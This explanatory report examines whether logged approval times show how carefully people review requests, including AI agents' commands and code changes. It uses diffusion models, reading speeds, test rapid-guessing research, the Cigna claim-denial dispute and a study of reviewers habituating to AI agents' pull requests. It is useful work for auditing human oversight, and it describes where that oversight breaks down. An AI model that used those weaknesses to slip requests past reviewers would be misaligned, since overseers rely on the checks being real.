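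According to *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024), a single person who must decide almost immediately answers in line with her initial bias.

The result applies to a reviewer who expects requests to be fine, such as the careless reviewer who starts 90% of the way to "approve". When he gets hard, bad requests, he approves 79% of them. He decides within ten seconds about 85% of the time, and approves 88% of those requests. When he takes longer, he approves only 28%, almost as few as if he had started from neutral.

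In the simple model, slower decisions are more accurate. This is the model's best case for trusting long decision times, but it helps less with a log of approvals. A reviewer's approvals of good and bad requests take equally long if the two kinds are equally hard. If half of the requests were bad, 45% of his approvals would be mistakes, whether they took two seconds or twenty. His slow decisions are more accurate because more of them are refusals.

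The group result also depends on conditions that most approval systems don't meet. Linn and colleagues find that in a group of about 100, the most biased member is almost certain to decide first if members' starting points are far enough apart and the evidence isn't too strong, but most requests have only one or two reviewers. The researchers also expect the results to change if group members influence each other or see much the same evidence, and both are common when colleagues review the same request.

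### Does it help to tell people to slow down?

Asking people to deliberate longer should help if they normally stop too soon, but bring little improvement if they already stop at a sensible point. Most earlier experiments could not separate these possibilities because they compared people who had to hurry with people who either had to take their time or could choose their own pace. A difference between the hurried and slow groups could come entirely from the harm done by hurrying.

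*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) therefore included all three groups in one experiment, with 1,706 participants recruited online. Each person answered twelve problems on which people often make statistical mistakes. One describes Linda, a bright former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asks people to rank several statements about her by probability. Many people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This cannot be right, because everyone who fits the longer statement also fits the shorter one.

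In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to give the first answer that came to mind, to reflect deeply on each problem, or, as a control, to give their best answer. The group told to give their first answer typically took 25 seconds per question and got 52.2% right. The control group took 33 seconds and got 58.9% right. The group told to reflect took 41 seconds and got 61.6% right.

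Hurrying lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while eight more seconds of reflection raised it by 2.7. The drop was statistically clear in every analysis. The gain was significant in only one of the main analyses, and only just (p = 0.049). It was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for who already knew the statistical rules that the problems require. The reflecting group had happened to score slightly higher on a test of those rules, which everyone had taken at least a day earlier.

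Knowing the rule mattered far more than the instructions. Each problem had two plain questions about the same rule, such as whether Sally's car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. In the control group, people who got both plain questions right solved 68.5% of the matching problems, and people who got neither right solved 26.5%. Lawson and colleagues had thought reflection might help mainly those who knew the rule, but found no sign of this.

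In an experiment in Nairobi, Enke and colleagues offered people about a month's salary for right answers. People took much longer, but in five of the six tasks they were hardly more accurate. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of right answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people know the arithmetic needed for at least one of its questions. Lawson and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps only those who have the knowledge to use it. Similarly, extra caution didn't help the reviewer who judged a set-up script by how routine it looked.

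The experiment used short statistical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and Lawson and colleagues warn against generalising to other kinds of problem. Because reflecting takes more effort than hurrying, people who said they had reflected as instructed may have complied less fully than people told to hurry. The researchers tried to allow for this by excluding people who seemed not to comply, and hurrying still reduced accuracy more than reflecting improved it. The experiment is good evidence against rushing reviewers but much weaker evidence for making them wait.

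### Problem solving and routine reading

The strongest evidence that people who take longer do better comes from tests of adult skills. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) analysed the computer records of 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 who took part in the German trial of an international survey. The reading tasks tested how well people understood texts. The problem-solving tasks involved several steps with tools such as search engines and web pages, for instance finding information that met several criteria.

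People who spent longer on problem-solving tasks were more likely to succeed, especially on harder tasks, but people who spent longer on reading tasks were less likely to succeed, especially on easier ones. For more skilled people, the benefit of extra time in problem solving was smaller, and the link between slow reading and failure was stronger.

Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference between reading and problem solving to how much of each task people can do by routine. Recognising words and joining sentences become automatic with practice, so a slow reader is often a less practised one. Problem solving requires people to plan and check their steps, which they can't do automatically, so extra time is more likely to be spent working carefully.

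The speed-accuracy trade-off concerns one person doing one task. In the survey, slower readers understood less than faster ones, but each reader would probably understand a text better if she slowed down. Similarly, an auditor who sees that the quicker reviewers get better results could wrongly conclude that everyone should work faster.

Other research also suggests that the effect of time depends on the kind of task. Goldhammer and colleagues cite a study by Neubauer of puzzles with abstract figures, in which time and test scores were unrelated overall, but slower people did worse on the easy puzzles and better on the hard ones. *Automatic for the kids* reports that an analysis of the survey's main data again found that time helped in problem solving, particularly on harder items. It also describes a study of about 2,000 young people in Finland, in which those with better reasoning ability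 spent longer on complex problems and solved more of them. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* similarly finds that students taking reading tests spent more time on harder tasks, and that more skilled readers spent more time overall.

Gonçalves's model predicts much the same pattern, with able people faster on simple tasks and slower on complex ones. But the survey data can't show that more time caused the success in problem solving. People who care about a test may both take longer and try harder, and those who find a problem hopeless may give up early. Either could link longer times with success even if the extra time itself didn't help.

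The pattern would still matter in an approval queue, because reviewing the requests involves both kinds of work. Checking that a folder's new name is the requested one is close to routine reading, and a reviewer who takes two minutes over it is probably struggling or doing something else. Working out what a set-up script will do by reading it and the files it calls is problem solving, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on that is more likely to get it right than one who spends ten seconds.

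## What else does a logged approval time measure, and when is a short one telling?

An approval log records only when an interval began and ended, so a reviewer who took two minutes to approve a set-up script may have spent most of that time on something else.

### The parts of a logged time

In an invented example, an agent sends a request at 9:00 and a reviewer approves it at 11:37. The 157 minutes break down like this:

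| Part | Time | Place in the laboratory models |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 2 hours 30 minutes | None, because each question appears when the participant is ready for it |
| Away from the screen | 6 minutes | None, and researchers discard such responses if they notice them |
| Reading the request | 45 seconds | Non-decision time, as far as reading is separate from weighing evidence |
| Deciding | 14 seconds | Decision time |
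| Clicking | 1 second | Non-decision time |

The drift-diffusion model applies at most to the last minute of the logged time, because drift rate, caution and starting point affect only the 14 seconds of deciding and perhaps part of the reading. If she had spent twice as long reading and deciding, the log would show 158 minutes instead of 157.

Differences in waiting time can hide differences in care unless logged times are averaged over a great many approvals. Suppose waiting times have a standard deviation of five hours and active review times have a standard deviation of three minutes. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between logged time and active time is 0.01, so sorting a log from longest to shortest would sort it almost entirely by waiting time.

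Logged approval times may also grow as scrutiny declines. A reviewer who trusts an agent may leave its requests until the end of the day because she expects no trouble from them, and then look at them only briefly.

### Longer times with fewer comments

Something like this may have happened among programmers who review AI agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a program. The pull requests came from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with at least 100 stars, a mark of popularity. They looked at the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months, and divided each person's reviews into an early and a late period.

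The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the early period to 36.8% in the late one. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often, and 28% approved less often.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Someone who saw only this figure and took long times as a sign of care would conclude that the reviewers had become much more careful. With the same increase, a bank that used approval times to show that its staff take care would appear to have improved by a factor of 3.5.

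Other evidence suggests the opposite. The average number of comments reviewers attached to particular lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. The number of words they wrote fell 28%. Reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose approval rate had stayed about the same wrote as many as before.

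Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good and rationally come to trust it more. They may have faced a growing backlog, deliberated for longer under pressure, and approved in the end. Or they may have approved out of habit and inspected less. The researchers favour habit because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more often but inspect just as closely. They think the longer times come from requests waiting in a queue before getting a shorter look.

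They also tried to rule out some simpler explanations. The median pull request did not get smaller. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. People who had reviewed the work of several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts, which suggests the change did not come from improvements in a single agent.

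None of this settles whether habit or trust explains the change. All four of the main agents received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. If it improved, rising approval was reasonable, and reviewers would also comment less because they found fewer faults, however closely they looked. So the link between approving more and commenting less is weaker evidence of habit than the researchers suggest. A pull request can also be easier to judge than another of the same size.

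The logged time counts all the hours since the pull request was opened, including nights, weekends and meetings, and nobody recorded how long the reviewer had the page open. It also covers all reviews, not only approvals, and in the first tenth of reviews, about six in ten were comments that neither approved nor requested changes. If a reviewer returns to a pull request after the agent has revised it, the time is still counted from the original opening, so a prompt second review can appear to have taken days. Yu and colleagues mention that a change in when agents submitted their work could also have lengthened the times. How long a review took was not reliably related to whether it ended in approval (a correlation of 0.08, p ≈ 0.21).

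The study shows that logged times can more than triple while visible reviewing falls, though it doesn't prove that the reviewers became careless. The extra 9.6 hours per review is far more than anyone plausibly spent reading.

### What a short time rules out

A logged approval time can include waiting, absence and clicking as well as reading and deciding, so it is an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent reading and deciding during that interval. This makes a short time informative even if the timing is crude. If a log shows that somebody approved a request four seconds after it appeared, she spent at most four seconds on it.

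Scrutiny takes time, so we can infer a lack of care from a very short approval time, even though we can't infer care from a long one. If examining a request takes at least twelve seconds and the reviewer had four, she didn't examine it.

To judge whether an approval was too quick for the material to have been read, one needs an estimate of the least time that reading takes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. The often-quoted normal speed of 300 is too high, partly because it is based on tests with short, easy texts.

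An average is a bad floor, though, because about half of all readers are faster. The floor should be based on a speed that hardly anyone can exceed and still understand the text. Brysbaert cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, who explain that people can't read more than 1,000 words per minute without severe loss of understanding, because the eye takes in only a few letters at each stop and needs time to move to the next. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* gives a stricter limit of about 800, the fastest speed with comprehension that researchers have confirmed in the laboratory. In that experiment the words appeared one after another in the same place, so readers didn't have to move their eyes.

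For a request with 200 words of explanation, these speeds give:

| Reading speed | Time needed for 200 words | Words read in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 238 words per minute (average) | 50 seconds | 40 |
| 300 (upper end for most adults) | 40 seconds | 50 |
| 800 (fastest confirmed) | 15 seconds | 133 |
| 1,000 (limit according to Rayner and colleagues) | 12 seconds | 167 |

A reviewer who approves this request after ten seconds has left at least a sixth of it unread, and probably four fifths. If she approves it after a minute, she has had time to read it all but may not have read any of it.

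These speeds are for prose. Code packs more meaning into each word, and careful readers often have to go back, so reading it properly probably takes longer than the table suggests. A minimum time based on prose speeds will therefore miss many careless approvals of code, but it will rarely flag someone who did read it.

The floor must also depend on the length of the request. Eight seconds is enough to read a folder's new name but not 200 words.

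### How much a short time and a long time change the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a logged time is as evidence of careful or careless approval. It is the share of careful approvals that take that long, divided by the share of careless ones that do. A ratio of 1 means the time provides no evidence, and the evidence gets stronger as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction.

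The following numbers are invented and refer to requests of 200 words. The last column assumes that half of all approvals are careful.

| Logged time | Careful approvals | Careless approvals | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the approval was careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 seconds | 2% | 50% | 1 to 25 | 4% |
| 12 seconds to 5 minutes | 68% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| Over 5 minutes | 30% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

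A time below the floor reduces the chance that the approval was careful from 50% to 4%. A time over five minutes raises it only from 50% to 60%, because delays and hard requests also lengthen careless approvals.

Different numbers would change the percentages, and some would make the longest times better evidence of care than the medium ones. But the cause of the imbalance doesn't depend on the numbers, because careful review takes some minimum time, while a careless reviewer can take any amount of time.

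A single short time can still mislead if carelessness is rare. When nine in ten approvals are careful, about a quarter of those under twelve seconds are careful too, even though only 2% of careful approvals are that fast. If each reviewer were either always careful or always careless, and the two times were independent, a second short approval by the same reviewer would lower the chance that she was careful to about 1%. Independence is doubtful, since a careful reviewer who often handles familiar requests will often be quick. But the example suggests looking at how often a reviewer is too fast, as researchers do with tests.

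### Rapid guessing in tests and surveys

In computer-based tests, some people answer so quickly that they can't have read the question. Researchers call this rapid guessing. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) gives two main reasons for it. In a high-stakes test with a time limit, people guess because they are running out of time, while in a test that doesn't count for much they usually lack motivation. Rapid guessers skim the question for keywords at most. People also guess when they read a question, can't solve it and choose the most likely answer, but this takes time, and how much depends on the question.

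*Response time effort* (Wise and Kong, 2005) proposes a measure of how hard a person tried. Researchers set a time threshold for each question, count any faster answer as a rapid guess, and calculate the share of the person's answers that were not rapid guesses. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applies the measure to a survey of students' knowledge. Students received credit for taking part, which tempted some of them to click through at random. Those in the bottom third by score had a cluster of very short times. After comparing several ways of setting thresholds, the researchers used five seconds for every question.

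A common rule is to exclude everyone whose response-time effort is below 0.9. A student who answers 20 questions, three of them in under five seconds each, scores 0.85 and is excluded. With two such answers, she scores exactly 0.9 and stays in.

A similar score for a reviewer would be the share of her approvals that took at least as long as the fastest possible reading of the request. But a student who waits six seconds before every random click gets a perfect "response-time effort" score of 1.0. A low score is good evidence of little effort, while a high score only means that the person rarely responded too quickly. Reviewers who know that their employer uses such a minimum time can learn to wait.

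People read about 20 words in five seconds at average speed, so a five-second threshold will miss many rapid guesses on questions that take half a minute to read. A higher threshold will catch more, but it will also flag some students who recognise a question and know the answer.

There are several methods for choosing a threshold. One sets it as a percentage of the average time people take over a question. Another sets it at the point where answers start to carry information about what the person knows. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) adds another method more than twenty years after the first ones, which suggests that choosing a threshold is difficult.

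The recorded times sometimes show where to set a cutoff for short ones. *A tale of two test setups* (2019) reports that low scorers on a test of electricity and magnetism fell into two groups, one that typically spent about 4 minutes on the whole test and one that spent about 15. The researchers called the first group "quick" and analysed only the rest. On a second platform, which showed one question per page, students took longer to finish the same test, and the boundary for quick responses was 8.8 minutes. A threshold from one screen design may therefore be wrong for another, so a company that changes its approval page may need a new limit.

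Groups of people can also differ in how fast they respond. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) reports that girls guessed rapidly less often than boys in low-stakes tests, and that in another study men did so more on an analytical test and women more on a quantitative one. Test takers' speed may also vary with their mother tongue. Brysbaert found that older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly. A generous floor does these slower readers no harm, but it is shorter than the time they need, so they could skip half of a request and still pass.

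Researchers who analyse tests can use accuracy to check a time threshold for spotting guesses. With four possible answers to each question, someone who guesses blindly is right about a quarter of the time. If answers faster than the threshold are right about that often and slower ones are right much more often, the threshold is probably sensible. Auditors can't check approval times this way, because when 98% of requests are fine, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time.

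### 1.2 seconds per claim

A well-known dispute about very short review times involves the American health insurer Cigna. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

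The system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it considers each acceptable. A computer flags claims in which the procedure and diagnosis don't match, and a company doctor signs the denials. Former employees said the doctors signed them in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took ten seconds.

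The doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, enough to read about five words at a typical reading speed. But the average doesn't show how long they spent on each claim. It would be the same if they had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the others. It does limit how many claims could have received a proper review. If a proper review takes at least two minutes, no more than 1% of the claims got one, about 3,000 out of 300,000.

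Even without logged times, the number of claims a reviewer decides limits the average time spent on each. According to a company spreadsheet, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone working 40 hours a week on nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each.

In 2023 Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It said it was incorrect that its doctors denied claims without examining them, and pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers in the spreadsheet.

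Patients sued Cigna over the denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the claim about 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says its doctors approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. It says they can be efficient because experts already examined the medical literature when writing the coverage policies. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

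A doctor who knows the policy by heart may need only a moment to see that two codes on a claim don't match, and one good reason is enough to refuse it. But a responsible reviewer has to make sure that no part of an agent's command is harmful before approving it. So a quick refusal is generally less suspicious than a quick approval.

But a mismatch is a sufficient reason only if nothing else in the patient's records could justify the test. ProPublica describes a Maryland physician whose $350 vitamin D blood test Cigna called not medically necessary and refused to cover, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. The company paid seven months after the test, and only once an outside doctor had reviewed the medical record and found the test justified. Doctors who had only seconds to decide can't have read records like his.

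No court has decided how long the doctors took or whether it was long enough. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives the figure of 1.2 seconds only as the patients' allegation, because a judge ruling on such a motion must assume the allegations are true. The judge dismissed the claim for the denied benefits themselves. He also found that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had shown, with no evidence to the contrary, that it had not used the system on their claims. He let the others continue with claims that Cigna had broken its duties to members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and had violated California's unfair competition law.

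Two of the original patients were still named as plaintiffs in August 2026. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

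### When a careful reviewer is very fast

Three ordinary situations can make a careful approval look impossibly quick.

In the first case, the request is familiar. A reviewer who has read a 200-word request to run a set of tests, and gets the same request the next morning, only has to recognise it and check that nothing has changed, which may take two seconds. In the invented table, 2% of careful approvals took less than twelve seconds. If familiar requests raised that to 25%, the chance that an approval this short was careful would rise from one in 25 to one in three. An auditor could apply the reading floor only to the words that are new since the reviewer last approved a similar request.

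A reviewer is also most likely to miss a small change, such as a different folder at the end of a long command, when the request is familiar. Her starting-point bias towards "approve" will be strong by then, and two seconds may be enough to recognise the request but not to notice the difference. The log entry is the same whether or not the command has changed.

In the second case, she has read the material elsewhere. A programmer may study an agent's changes for half an hour in her own editor, or review them with a colleague, and open the approval page only to click the button. The logged time is then no longer an upper limit on the time she spent. Cigna makes a version of this argument when it says that its coverage policies contain the medical reasoning, although the policies can contain only what is true of patients in general. Someone who claims to have read a request elsewhere may be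 right, but a system that measures only active time on the approval page would not help her prove it.

In the third, she approves requests in batches. Suppose she spends ten minutes going through a list of 50 requests and approves them all with one click. If the log counts from the moment she opened the list, it shows ten minutes for each request, more than eight hours in total. If it counts from the previous approval, it shows ten minutes for the first and nothing for the other 49. Dividing the time equally gives 12 seconds each. The last two methods both add up to the ten minutes she spent, but neither shows how she divided the time, and she may have spent nine minutes on a single request.

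## Can a statistical model separate a reviewer's care from the ease of the case?

A statistical model can separate a reviewer's care from the ease of the case if an auditor has many decisions on comparable cases and knows which decisions were wrong. Decision times alone aren't enough, because different combinations of care and difficulty can produce the same time.

Suppose we know that a reviewer starts from neutral, needs no time to read or click, and takes 9.2 seconds on average. In the drift-diffusion model, all of these pairs of drift rate and caution give that average:

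| Drift rate | Caution | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 99.9% |

The second row is the careless reviewer on the hard request, and the last is the careful reviewer on the easy one. Someone who knew only the average couldn't tell either reviewer from a person guessing. To narrow it down, an analyst needs other information, such as how long other people took on the same case or how often the reviewer was wrong.

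### Comparing a time with the usual time for the case

Researchers who analyse tests have a similar problem, since a slow answer can mean a slow student or a long question. In 2007 Wim van der Linden, a specialist in educational testing, set out a framework for speed and accuracy that treats time with a lognormal model. Applied to approvals, it would be:

log time = log of the case's typical time − the reviewer's speed + noise

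The model uses the logarithm of decision time because a person's speed tends to affect their times proportionally. A slow reader takes perhaps 25% longer over everything, rather than five seconds longer. Logarithms also shorten the long tail of slow responses, so the noise roughly follows a bell curve.

Suppose a request usually takes 40 seconds and the reviewer is 25% slower than average. We would expect her to take 50 seconds, but she approves it after 20. The natural logarithm of 20/50 is −0.92, so if the noise in log time has a standard deviation of 0.4, her time is about 2.3 standard deviations below what we expected. Only about one in 90 of her approvals would be that quick by chance. If the request usually takes 15 seconds, we would expect her to take 19, so 20 is ordinary.

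This is better than a single time limit for every request, but at a rate of one in 90, a log of 10,000 approvals by people working in their usual way would contain about 110 that look this quick. The model also can't show why a decision took unusually long. If she took three minutes over the 40-second request, that would be 3.2 standard deviations longer than expected, whether she was checking the command or talking to a colleague.

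The model has trouble detecting skimming when everyone skims the same kind of case. If all reviewers approve a certain 200-word request in about ten seconds, its typical time is ten seconds, and another ten-second approval looks normal. A minimum reading time would still catch these approvals, because it doesn't depend on what other reviewers do.

Something similar can happen with one reviewer. If she spends a quarter of the usual time on every request, the model will estimate that she is fast and predict fast approvals from her, so none of them will stand out. Her estimated speed is a clue, but it could mean either that she is an expert or that she doesn't read the requests. Van der Linden's framework also models whether answers are right, which would help tell these apart, but that requires an answer key, which an approval queue, unlike a test, normally doesn't have.

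Test questions also have hundreds of answers each, whereas usually only one person reviews a given request. An analyst therefore has to predict the request's typical time from features such as its length and the kind of command. Suppose these predictions are typically off by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.6. Combined with the noise of 0.4, this gives a spread of 0.64. The 20-second approval is now only 1.4 standard deviations below the predicted time, and about one in 13 ordinary approvals would look as quick.

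The model's features may also miss what makes a request hard. Of two commands with the same length and type, one can be much harder to follow than the other, so a reviewer who is merely confused may look unusually thorough. And if one reviewer handles all the database requests, the analyst can't tell whether long decision times are due to her or to the type of request.

### Using mistakes as well as times

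The lognormal model describes how long people take but has no parameter for caution. The EZ-diffusion model, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues published in 2007, includes one. It is a simplified drift-diffusion model that needs only three figures for each person and type of case: the share of correct answers, the average time and the variance of the times.

Accuracy alone is no better than time alone at separating a reviewer's care from the ease of the case. The careful reviewer gets 86% of hard requests right, but the careless reviewer would also get 86% right on somewhat easier requests, with a drift rate of 0.925. She takes 26.9 seconds on average and he takes 7.9. Because their accuracy is equal, the difference in time does show that she is more cautious.

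EZ-diffusion generalises this reasoning. Call the share of right answers P, the average time M and the variance of the times V. If P is more than a half and the noise has a size of one, the formulas are:

L = ln(P / (1 − P))

v = [L × (P − ½ − L × P × (1 − P)) / V]^¼

a = L / v

T = M − (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

L, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, equals the drift rate v multiplied by the caution a. The variance of the response times helps separate v from a. The average would be less suitable because it includes the time for reading and clicking. If that time is constant, it delays every response equally without spreading them out, so the variance reflects only the deciding. Once v and a are known, the last formula subtracts the average decision time from the average total time to get the non-decision time T.

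The careless reviewer gets 27% of the hard requests wrong, so L is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. His times have a standard deviation of 7.4 seconds. In units of ten seconds that is 0.74, and the variance is 0.55. The formulas give:

| | Careless reviewer, hard request | Careful reviewer, easy request |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Standard deviation | 7.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
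| Wrong answers | 27% | 0.06% |
| L | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Estimated drift rate | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Estimated caution | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Estimated non-decision time | 0 | 0 |

These are the values the example started with, even though the two reviewers' average times are identical. If both reviewers also took exactly five seconds to read each request, both averages would rise to 14.2 seconds. The formulas would still give the right drift rates and cautions, along with a non-decision time of five seconds.

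The result is neat because the example satisfies all of the model's assumptions, including constant reading times. In practice, reading times vary. If the careful reviewer's reading time averaged ten seconds with a standard deviation of five, the formulas would attribute that extra variation to her decision process. Her estimated caution would be about 20% too high, and her estimated reading time would be six seconds instead of ten.

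Her near-perfect accuracy is another difficulty. She makes one mistake in about 1,600 decisions, so in a sample of 100 she will probably make none. P is then 100%, L is infinite and the formulas break down. The usual remedy is to count half a mistake, which makes P 99.5%. The formulas then give a caution of 2.9 instead of 3.7 and a drift rate of 1.8 instead of 2, and they count 1.3 seconds of her decision time as non-decision time. With 1,000 decisions and no mistakes, the same correction gives a caution of 3.8. So for very accurate reviewers, the estimate depends partly on how many decisions the analyst has.

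EZ-diffusion assumes that people start halfway between the two answers, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an approval queue. If the careless reviewer starts 90% of the way to "approve" and sees only good requests that are hard to judge, he approves 97% of them, in 2.6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds. From these figures, EZ-diffusion estimates a caution of 2.2, slightly above the true value, and a drift rate of 1.5, three times the true value, which makes the hard requests look easy.

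The formulas also give him a non-decision time of −4.4 seconds, which is impossible, so an analyst would know something is wrong. But if he also took ten seconds to read each request, the estimate would be a plausible 5.6 seconds. A better check is to compare how long his approvals and refusals take, since his refusals take about five times as long. However, he refuses only three in every hundred good requests, so it would take a long record to see this clearly. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues mention an extension of the method that allows for a biased starting point.

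They also report the objection that the model is "too EZ" because it can't reproduce all the patterns that the full drift-diffusion model explains. To find out how much this matters, they simulated pairs of groups that differed in one quantity. Each group had 10 to 50 people, and each person made 50, 100 or 200 decisions. Although the data came from the full model, EZ-diffusion detected differences in drift rate and caution more often than the full model did. It gave steadier results because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

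The advantage in detecting drift-rate differences remained when people's starting points varied, but most of the simulated starting points were close to halfway, far from the 90% in the example. The simulations support using the method to compare, say, two teams of reviewers who each decide at least 50 comparable cases with known answers, but not to assess a single approval, which has no variance or error rate.

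### A diffusion model for everyday answers

Researchers have separated caution from drift rate in response times recorded outside the laboratory. In *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) studied short surveys that 954 Americans aged 50 or over answered on their own phones during daily life. The participants received up to six surveys a day for a week and completed 29,067 in all. The researchers analysed how long people took to rate how angry, dejected, frustrated, lonely and stressed they had just been feeling, on a scale from 0 to 100.

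These questions have no right answers, so the researchers couldn't use error rates. They turned each rating into yes or no, depending on which half of the scale it fell in, and used a version of the drift-diffusion model designed for such questions. In this version, the drift rate reflects how far the person's state is from the point where she would be undecided. Someone furious or perfectly calm can quickly say whether she is angry, while someone slightly irritated takes longer.

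The model also gives each question a difficulty and a time pressure that are the same for everybody. The researchers could estimate these because everyone answered the same five questions repeatedly. The remaining variation in a person's answers and times could then reflect her own drift rate and caution on that occasion.

People who were working when the survey arrived had drift rates about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than at other times, and their caution was about an eighth of a standard deviation lower. Lower drift rates lengthen responses and lower caution shortens them, and these people took only 0.05 standard deviations longer to respond. During leisure and other recovery activities, drift rates and caution were both slightly higher, and response times did not detectably differ. A distracted reviewer who also demands less evidence could therefore take about as long as usual.

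People also got faster with practice. The median time per question was 6.4 seconds in the first survey and 4.1 seconds after ten to twelve surveys. Drift rates rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and caution fell by slightly more than that. So people seem to have become both better at answering and less careful. A reviewer who approves an agent's requests every day could change in both ways, and you could not tell from a log of falling decision times how much each change contributed.

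The two quantities together accounted for 97% of the differences in average time between people, but this is weaker evidence for the estimates than it seems, because the researchers had estimated them from the same times. A better test is whether the estimates agree across different questions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three questions about stressful events, people who seemed cautious on one set of questions tended to seem cautious on the other. The same was true of drift rate, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.77. For changes within a person from one survey to the next, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.39, which is too weak to judge anyone's care on a single occasion.

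Schneider and colleagues suggest that low caution may be a better sign of careless answers than a short time is. They haven't tested this against other signs of carelessness, such as giving every question the same rating, but propose doing so next. They also left out answers that took more than 30 seconds, about 1% of the total, and the model fitted the longest remaining times less well. Many approvals take longer than 30 seconds, and an auditor might be tempted to count those as careful.

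### People who use AI advice

Several researchers have suggested using the same kind of model to study people who work with AI. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) discusses the placebo effect of AI, in which people perform differently because they believe an AI system is helping them. It argues that the drift-diffusion model could show where the effect comes from. For example, people who think they have help might settle for less evidence or take it in faster.

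*A race to belief* (2025) fits a diffusion model to students' choices between an AI and a human as a source of information in 30 situations. Evidence built up towards the AI for questions of knowledge, with a drift rate of 1.26, and towards the human for social questions, with a drift rate of 0.70. The starting point was 52% of the way from the AI to the human, so the students had almost no general leaning before they considered the situation. However, the students were choosing whom to ask, which is different from the position of a reviewer who has approved hundreds of an agent's requests.

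Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a model for that position in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*. They expect people who are used to fluent AI answers to start very close to "accept" and so decide quickly on little evidence. As a remedy, they suggest interfaces that make people deal with disagreement, for instance by having a second AI argue against the first. They would consider this successful if the starting point moved back to neutral and people relied on a high drift rate to reach a decision.

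Xu and colleagues have not fitted the model to any data. Their second criterion is also a problem because the drift rate depends on the case as well as the reviewer. If the second AI made the right answer obvious, the drift rate would rise without anybody thinking harder. An experimenter would have to know how much easier the new interface had made the cases before attributing a higher drift rate to the reviewers.

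For use outside the laboratory, they also suggest treating hesitation before a decision as a sign of System 2 thinking. This reverse inference, from a long decision time to reflection, fits poorly with their own warning that analytical reasoning and being overwhelmed can look alike in ordinary usage data. They do propose combining hesitation with other signs, such as how far people click into the evidence and how complex their written objections are.

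Other researchers leave out decision times and use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how ready they are to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to distinguish people who reject too much advice in general from people who can't tell good advice from bad. Advising people to accept more could help the first group but would not help the second recognise mistakes.

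In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people took 48.5 seconds on average with an AI designed to help them consider hypotheses and 28.9 seconds with one that made recommendations. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their ability to tell the cases apart. But people who received recommendations were more inclined to say yes than a control group, and this tendency grew during the experiment. The researchers found no such change in the slower group. An auditor would have been right to infer from these times that the interface changed how people decided, but not that the extra 20 seconds reduced mistakes.

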